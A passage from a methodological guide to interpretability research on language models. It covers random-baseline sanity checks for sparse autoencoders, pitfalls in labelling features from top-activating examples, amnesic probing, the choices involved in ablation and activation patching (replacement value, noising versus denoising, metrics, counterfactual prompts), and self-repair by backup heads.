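H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while features in the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many tokens and were easy to label correctly, a difference that the average label score did not show.

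Why would a random network have sparse features at all? Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparsity is already in the text, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Suppose the input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zeros and each column of D is the direction for one entry. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

The random layer changes the directions but not the sparse list z, so an SAE can find z about as well after the layer as before it. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in real transformers.

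SAE researchers replied quickly in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Several commenters accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring method, because features that respond to a single token are the easiest to label. One said they would bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse than those from real language models. Another pointed out that Anthropic had run the same check on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version had many single-token features, and Anthropic's researchers could not make much sense of the rest.

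These replies seem mostly right, and the paper's own entropy results support them. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title attributes the problem to the metrics. But a study that offers a high average label score as its evidence still needs the random baseline, and a claim about one feature needs a check that the feature does more than detect one word.

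### Random parts inside the SAE

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds one direction for each feature. It rebuilds the activation x as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + a constant

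where the z's come from the encoder and most are zero, and the d's are the decoder's directions. People usually take the d's to be the concepts that the model uses. In a real model nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers began with data they had made themselves.

The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and called these the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with random strengths. In one version of the data, every feature was equally likely to be active, while in the other, which is closer to real text, some features were far more common than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and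 0 means a right angle.

When all features were equally common, three kinds of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reproduced about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. TopK found 99.9%. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features on every input, whereas BatchTopK, for example, fixes only the average over a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues think the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. When some features were more common than others, all four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

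A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right parts. This result comes from artificial data with independent features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that synthetic tests of SAEs are usually too small and unrealistic. Their benchmark has correlated and hierarchical features. Korznikov and colleagues ran the four kinds of SAE on it with 20 active features. TopK was again the best, with an average similarity of 0.64 between each true feature and its closest match. The others scored between 0.31 and 0.44.

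For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines, each with a part that training could not freely change:

- *Frozen decoder.* The directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* The directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely settles which inputs activate a feature. The activation threshold and the decoder still learn.

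The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. The researchers labelled features automatically and tested the labels on new text. For sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how well it classified new texts. For causal editing, they changed feature values to change one fact and leave others alone. For example, a successful edit would change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer about which language people speak there would still be French.

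The best baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. No single baseline achieved all three results, as the scores for BatchTopK with about 160 active features show:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
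| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The sparse probing result is the easiest to explain. Among 73,728 features, one will match almost any concept by chance, just as activity in part of the salmon's brain matched the task by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also attribute the result to the size of the dictionary. A researcher who searches a large SAE for "the deception feature" and finds one that classifies well should run the same search on a frozen SAE before drawing conclusions from it.

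The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a little too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They also reproduced more variance in all 30, though the gaps on these measures were often small.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with any given true feature. The baseline therefore cannot match such features closely, but training can still turn its directions towards them. They partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which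 cuts the learned component to about 0.31. The sparse probing score then fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68, so these scores probably don't depend much on finding the right directions.

Some of the editing scores are less informative than they appear. The score averages two things, whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and all its baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so no method there worked well enough for a useful comparison. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet still scored 0.485. The useful comparison is in layer 12, where both the trained and the soft-frozen SAE score about 0.7.

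TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again performed nearly as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the simplified data. They also say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not the method itself.

A null control shows how high a score can go without the right features. It also helps to know what score perfect features would get. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes both comparisons on artificial data. Its broken SAEs have either random weights or decoder directions shuffled among the features, while its "perfect oracle" has 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. If a benchmark can't separate the oracle from the broken SAEs, researchers have no reason to trust its ranking of the ordinary SAEs in between.

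### How examples produce a misleading label

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that labels based on the most activating texts can be misleading. The researchers collected the sentences that most activated individual BERT neurons in several datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the same neuron appeared to have a different theme in another dataset. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

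They traced the illusion partly to the data. Any one collection of text covers a narrow range of English, and its sentences occupy their own region of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along a direction tend to come from one part of that region, so they resemble one another even if the direction as a whole has no simple meaning. A researcher can detect this by repeating the search on a different kind of text. If a feature's top examples are all about refused visas in news articles but closing brackets in computer code, then "refusal" describes at best part of what the feature responds to.

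Reading only the texts that activate a feature most strongly causes a separate problem. For example, a researcher might label a feature "refusal" because nearly all its top examples contain a refusal, and then also sample texts that activate it less strongly.

| Strength of activation | Share of all activations | Share of sampled texts that contain a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 96% |
| Middle | 19% | 40% |
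| Low | 80% | 10% |

Overall, only about 17% of the activations occur on refusals (0.01 × 96% + 0.19 × 40% + 0.80 × 10%). The label describes the strongest activations quite well but most of the feature's activity badly. Weak activations might have little effect on the model, which would make the label less misleading, but the researcher has to show this.

Korznikov and colleagues allowed for this when scoring labels by testing each one on 50 texts that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 that do not activate it. They also looked at image features in CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, at four activation levels, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained features looked clearer than random ones, but many were ambiguous.

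The texts that do not activate the feature should be chosen as carefully as those that do. If they come from random web pages, almost any label on roughly the right subject will separate them from the activating texts. For the refusal feature, the researcher should include near misses, such as apologies, warnings, and polite requests that somebody accepted. They should also look for refusals that do not activate the feature, since a list of activating examples cannot include them.

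### From reading a property to removing it

None of these checks can show that a model uses what a probe reads. Elazar and colleagues tried to close this gap with *Amnesic Probing* (2021), which removes the property from the activations and measures the effect on behaviour. They asked, for example, whether BERT needs parts of speech to predict a missing word. The method trains a linear probe for the property and then deletes the direction w that the probe found:

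x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

The edited activation x′ has a score of zero along w. Another probe may still detect the property along a different direction, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the resulting activations.

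Deleting many directions could harm the model regardless of what they represented, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions and compared the damage. Their main finding was that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model's word predictions worsened when that property was removed. A researcher who ranks properties by probe accuracy may therefore get their importance quite wrong.

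The interpretation still depends on what the edit removed. A linear method can leave the property in a form that no linear probe finds but a later layer can use, so unchanged performance could mean that the property was never fully removed. The method can also remove too much. Part of speech correlates with word endings and word identity, so deleting everything that predicts "verb" may also delete some of what distinguishes "walked" from "table". A drop in performance could then come from losing information about the word rather than its part of speech.

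Canby and colleagues studied this tension in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025). They call an edit complete if it thoroughly changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This selectivity has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure, which compares two accuracies.) They combine the two, each on a scale from 0 to 1, in a score for reliability:

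reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

This average stays low when either part is low. For example, a hypothetical edit that scores 0.95 for completeness and 0.40 for selectivity gets 0.56, while a gentler one that scores 0.70 on both gets 0.70. Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between the two across the methods they tested, and no method was reliable in every layer. Edits that removed a property also did much worse than edits that changed it to another value, such as turning a singular noun into a plural one. Ordinary text rarely contains a noun with no number at all, so it is hard to say what a model's behaviour on one would show.

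## Choosing an ablation or an activation patch

"Ablating this head lowers performance" could describe many different experiments. The researcher may have replaced the head's output with zeros or with its value on another sentence, and may have measured performance as accuracy or as a logit difference. These choices can change the result, but *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave them implicit. For an ablation or activation patch, a researcher has to choose a component, a replacement for its activation, the run that receives the replacement, and a metric.

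### Which component to change

Most searches go from coarse to fine. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to begin by patching the residual stream at one layer and one token, which shows roughly how far the relevant information has travelled. Researchers then patch the outputs of single heads and MLPs, and finally use path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component. Without path patching, a large effect from patching one head could mean either that the head writes to the output directly or that it acts through a later head.

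Patching several layers at once gives clearer plots, but they are easy to misread. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They then restored each layer alone and added up the effects. The joint patches gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums, respectively. Because a joint peak reflects several layers working together, they recommend trying single layers first.

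The size of the unit can also change the conclusion. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the most important parts of five models for each of six tasks. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. When the parts were individual neurons inside the MLPs, the gap was 29.4 points. From the first result alone, a researcher would have concluded that these models have no task-specific parts. But the important neurons varied between examples. The shared set typically covered 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLPs.

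Even after choosing a head, a researcher can ablate something else by mistake. In GPT-2's code, the 12 heads of a layer produce 12 short lists of numbers. The layer joins these end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, which spreads each head's output over all the entries of the stream. To remove one head, the researcher has to zero its list before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, which removes a little of every head's contribution. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the faulty and correct versions were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads (0.057), and the two versions' top five heads did not overlap. Before the experiment, Huang's own code checks that the edit zeroes only the chosen head's list and that removing the edit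 restores the original output exactly.

### What to put in its place

An appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, splits a head's output on an input x into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

A head's output on a text x can be written as h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a set of reference texts and δ(x) is the difference from that average on x. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces h(x) with μ, so it removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces h(x) with h(x′), the head's output on another input, which swaps δ(x) for δ(x′). If the researcher writes x′ to match x in all but one respect, resample ablation becomes activation patching with a matched counterfactual.

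Suppose a head's output along one direction is 5.0 on average, 5.2 for the running example, and 4.7 for the same sentence with the two names swapped.

| Replacement | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5.2 |
| Mean | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Value from the exchanged sentence | 4.7 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation makes by far the largest change, almost all of it to the constant part, which carries no information about Mary or John. Later layers that have always received about 5 from this head may work badly when they receive 0, so the answer could get worse even if the model didn't need anything the head computed about the names. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports results that fit this account. Its method cuts a model down to the parts needed for one task, and with zero ablation the smaller model had to keep more components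 to perform well.

Mean ablation can also produce an unnatural value. If a head writes +1 when the repeated name came first and −1 when it came second, its mean is about 0, which later layers may never have received. The mean also depends on which texts are averaged, so a report of mean ablation should specify them. An average over Mary-and-John sentences keeps whatever they all share, such as the prediction of a name after "gave a drink to", while an average over web pages mostly loses it.

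Resampling uses only values that the head produces. But those values carry information from another sentence, and the rest of the network may act on it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of harm "spoofing". It proposes replacing the activation with whichever constant gives the lowest loss, and argues that any additional harm under zero, mean or resample ablation comes from spoofing, not from the missing information. However, the researcher has to fit a constant for every component, and should do so on sentences that are not in the test.

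Recent evidence is mixed on how much the replacement matters. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. The drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on how they had selected the neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly compares zero, mean and counterfactual ablation of the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares methods for ranking a model's parts by importance, finds that some of the best methods under patching do much worse under zero ablation.

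These results are probably compatible. Li and Subramani ablated large sets of components, which does a lot of damage whatever the replacement, but the choice of replacement could easily decide the result for a single head with a small effect. Mean ablation isn't always more informative. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, it barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation and sensibly described large drops only as evidence of "necessity under complete removal".

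Researchers can also corrupt a run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". On factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLP layers around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with replaced words, which produced hardly any peak there.

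They also corrupted the second name in Mary-and-John sentences, either by adding noise or by changing "John" to "Mary", and then restored one head at a time. Different heads appeared important under the two corruptions. With noise, one early head that normally helps by marking the repeated name appeared to harm the answer.

The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism Zhang and Nanda wanted to study. After the word swap, the three late heads that copy the answer attended as they do on ordinary sentences, with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21, compared with 0.58 on the right name in ordinary sentences). Restoring the heads that suppress the repeated name recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped run (a share of 1.04), but only about half in the noisy run (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative,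 and their models had at most 6 billion parameters. They recommend swapping words whenever a suitable word of the same length exists.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a matched prompt over ablation in most situations, because patching changes one property and controls for the rest. Later work gives a good reason not to rely on patching alone. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small models of Python code. In one task, the model has to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. Each pair of prompts used the same variable name and differed only in the variable's type. The model has to carry the name to the last token to find out the type, but patching missed the part of the model that does this, because the name was identical in both prompts.

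Mean ablation over the model's training text did find that part. Gao and colleagues report that patching made it easier to get good scores, but the circuits were less satisfying. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) had expected mean ablation and patching to give similar results in circuit tests. The variable-name example shows how they can differ. Patching is better for tracing one property, and mean ablation for finding everything the model needs for the task.

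### Which run receives the patch

Patching requires two runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run uses the altered prompt. Researchers can copy activations in either direction:

- *Noising* copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, to see whether the behaviour breaks.
- *Denoising* copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour returns.

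Neither noising nor denoising has to involve random noise, despite the names. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. Suppose the model answers "Mary" only when the third component is active. In an AND arrangement, both A and B must have their clean values to activate it, while in an OR arrangement one is enough.

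| A | B | Answer with AND | Answer with OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Mary | Mary |
| Corrupted | Clean | John | Mary |
| Clean | Corrupted | John | Mary |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | John | John |

Noising A means moving from the top row to the second, and denoising A means moving from the bottom row to the third.

| Experiment | Result with AND | Result with OR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | Mary changes to John | No change |
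| Denoise A | No change | John changes to Mary |

Suppose a behavior depends on two components, A and B. If it needs both (AND), noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either is enough (OR), denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising only one has no effect. So the lack of an effect when patching in one direction is weak evidence that a component does nothing. OR arrangements occur in real models, for instance when backup components take over from ablated ones.

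A successful denoising patch also shows that a component is "sufficient" only in a narrow sense, because the patch relies on everything the two prompts have in common and everything the component had already received in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's work. Denoising the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only denoised would find the neuron and miss the head, while noising would reveal both.

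Many components contribute additively, so noising and denoising one of them have effects of the same size. For example, if A and B each raise the logit difference by 2, together taking it from −1 to 3, then noising A lowers it from 3 to 1 and denoising A raises it from −1 to 1.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used these differences to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small, including on the Mary-and-John task. They classed a connection as AND if only a noising search found it, as OR if only a denoising search found it, and as additive if both did. They then removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Removing two AND connections had about as much effect as removing one, while removing two additive connections had much more. Removing a single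 OR connection had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed because they classed a connection as OR only if the noising search had not found it.

Chen and colleagues also found that OR connections into a component came almost entirely from parts with the same function, while AND connections usually came from parts with different functions. This is decent evidence that Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical arrangements exist in a real model. But if the settings make one search keep many more connections than the other, additive connections end up in the AND or OR group, so Chen and colleagues kept the numbers about equal. Removing the circuits found by searching in both directions did more damage than removing those found by noising alone, but both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run in isolation.

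### Which number to read

Take the running example as the clean prompt, and change its second "John" to "Mary" for the corrupted one, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The logit difference is "Mary" minus "John" in every run. Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run, and 2.0 after the researcher copies one head's clean output into the corrupted run. The share of the difference that the patch recovers is

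(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

A share of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean value. The shares of different components need not add up to 1. If A and B form a perfect OR, patching either one alone gives a share of 1, and if they form a perfect AND, it gives a share of 0. This head's share of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that it produces 75% of the effect.

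A patched difference of 2.0 can also arise in more than one way. In every run in the invented numbers below, all other tokens combined have the same weight as one token with a logit of 15.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 3.0 | 49% |
| Corrupted | 13 | 14 | −1.0 | 9% |
| Patch that mostly raises "Mary" | 15 | 13 | 2.0 | 47% |
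| Patch that only lowers "John" | 13 | 11 | 2.0 | 12% |

One patch raises the score of "Mary" and the other only lowers the score of "John", but both recover 0.75 of the logit difference. Both also recover all of the accuracy, if accuracy means that "Mary" scores above "John". However, the first patch recovers 95% of the lost probability and the second recovers 7%. The second patch removes the model's preference for "John" without making "Mary" a likely answer, and a researcher who looks only at the logit difference would miss this. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the scores of the individual answers as well.

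They also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. If the patched model has no preference between the names, the difference is 0 and the recovered share is (0 + 1) / 4, or 0.25. If the two prompts have opposite differences of 3.0 and −3.0, the same damage gives a recovered share of 0.5. Hanna and colleagues instead change the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The corrupted difference is then close to 0, so a patch that only damages the model recovers almost nothing.

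Probability has its own problems as a metric. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second name, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. One of the two heads known to work against the right answer scored −0.022, so it was missed. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no such floor.

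Accuracy is an even worse measure of small effects. Huang found that GPT-2 small got 0% of simple additions and 99.5% of copying problems right. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, the model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. The log-probability of the right answer could change in both cases.

Li and Subramani ran into both limits of accuracy as a measure. One of their Gemma models scored 51% on logical expressions with a true-or-false answer, which is close to chance, so an ablation could hardly lower its accuracy. On Mary-and-John sentences, ablating 256 SAE features that many examples shared left accuracy at 100%, and they concluded that these features encode the sentence template, not the choice of name. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because the probability of the right name could fall a long way and still be the highest.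 Their second test gives better evidence, because ablating each sentence's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20.

The logit difference is the best default for a task with one right answer and one natural wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend it, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics but trust this one most when they disagree. A task with many right answers needs a different metric. For example, any ending above 41 correctly completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", so Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of the wrong years from that of the right ones. If a task has no clear set of right answers, the researcher can use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole set of probabilities has moved, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task.

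### Writing the counterfactual prompt

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. If one prompt ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", the patch locates where the model determines which fact to recall. The two prompts should therefore differ only in the property that the claim is about.

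In the running example, Wang and colleagues had to separate two signals, the repeated name and its position. To find out which signal certain heads pass along, a researcher can run the model on another sentence and copy those heads' output into the run on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table adapts three sentences from Heimersheim and Nanda's list.

| Sentence that supplies the heads' output | Repeated name, and its place | Answer if the heads pass along the name | Answer if the heads pass along the place |
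|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary, first | John | John |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Mary, second | John | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John, first | Mary | John |

With the sentence in the top row, the heads would carry a signal to avoid either "Mary" or the first name, and in the running example "Mary" is the first name. This sentence is the most obvious counterfactual because it changes only one word, but it changes both properties, so it can't separate the two explanations. The other sentences change more words but only one of these properties each, and the number of relevant properties changed is what matters, not the number of words.

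The bottom row also needs a different calculation. "Mary" is the right answer to both sentences, so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal, and calculating the recovered share would mean dividing by almost zero. The researcher should report the change in the logit difference instead.

All the sentences in the table have the same number of tokens, with the names in the same places and the same wording around them, because patching copies activations position by position. If the tokenizer split the replacement for the second "John" into two tokens, every later word would shift by one position, and the researcher would copy the activation for "gave" into the place of "a". It is also best to keep the punctuation and grammar the same, because the patch would otherwise pick up components that respond to those changes.

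The model should also be able to do the task. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the task of naming a word's category, such as gems for diamonds, and dropped every example on which the model barely favoured the right answers.

The components that activation patching identifies can depend on which word the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. Almost every method found all three when they changed the first two names instead. They recommend trying different words where the task allows it.

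Some widely used prompt pairs change less than they appear to. For multiple-choice science questions, Li and Subramani reorder the answer options so that the right answer has a different letter. The question and format stay fixed, so the pair works well for finding where the model selects a letter. But both prompts require the same scientific knowledge, so patching between them would be a poor way to find where the model recalls it.

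Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when searching for what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts when confirming the result. The variable-name example from Gao and colleagues supports using a wide range, because prompt pairs that never change the name can't test the part of the model that carries it. The table below matches common questions to interventions.

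| Question | Intervention | What to read | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour survive if this component writes nothing? | Zero ablation | Logit difference, and the score of each answer | Later layers fail because zero is an unusual value |
| Does the behaviour depend on how this component's output varies between inputs? | Mean ablation over named texts | Logit difference | The average keeps information about the task, or never occurs naturally |
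| Does the behaviour depend on this component having processed this particular input? | Resample ablation with many other inputs | Average change in the logit difference | The inserted value misleads later layers |
| Does the clean behaviour need this component to have its clean value? | Noising from a matched prompt | Fall in the logit difference | Misses components that can stand in for each other |
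| Is this component's clean value enough to bring the behaviour back? | Denoising into a matched prompt | Recovered share, and the score of each answer | Misses components that only work together, and gives credit for confusion |
| Which of two properties does this component pass along? | Patching from prompts that each change one property | Change in the logit difference | The prompts differ in a further property |
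| Does this component act through one particular later component? | Path patching | Change in the logit difference, or in the later component's attention | Other routes remain untested |

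## Reading an intervention when the model compensates or the edit takes another route

A researcher can choose a suitable component, replacement and metric, run the intervention correctly, and still draw the wrong conclusion. A part that matters can seem unimportant, as when other heads compensated for the loss of the three that copy "Mary" to the output. It is just as easy to conclude that an unimportant part matters, because a patch can have a large effect through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary text.

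### Compensation for a missing part

Wang and colleagues named the heads that took over "backup name movers" and suspected that dropout had produced them. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, which favors networks with spare parts that can do the same job. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

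McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also harm any later layer that relies on the missing output.

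Ablating the attention heads of layer 18, for example, made those of layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, an attention layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would have a total effect of only about 0.6.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several families of models, on ordinary training text. They define

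self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the actual change minus the expected change, or −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair for many late heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's logit.

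Part of the repair requires no other component to change at all. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer with nothing after it but this step,

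change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The same change adds only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3, which is another reason to prefer that metric. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

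They also describe a simple case of what they call anti-erasure. A head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. It would be wrong to conclude that the head does little or that another component took over its function.

### Finding out whether a part was idle

When ablating a component has only a small effect, the researcher should also measure the component's direct effect and ablate it together with whatever might replace it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the Mary-and-John task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three usual heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would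 suggest.

They looked for unlabelled backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the three usual heads in place and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model, although it was 93% for a ranking based on which heads are active together. When they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at a similar depth, the method's figure fell to about 40%, so its results depend on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

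A further test shows whether the backups actually preserve the answer:

1. Ablate the three usual heads and record the logit difference.
2. Ablate them again, but hold the suspected backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they can't respond.
3. Subtract the second result from the first. What remains is the repair that depends on the backups' response.

Holding the eight known backup heads fixed caused an extra loss of 0.57, twice the original drop of 0.28. Holding eight random heads fixed caused an extra loss of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37 between runs, so the result for the known backups is less decisive on its own than it looks. The eight heads selected by Gong and colleagues' ranking differed much more clearly from the random heads, with an extra loss of 0.90. The method is less well supported elsewhere. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, its ranking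 agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

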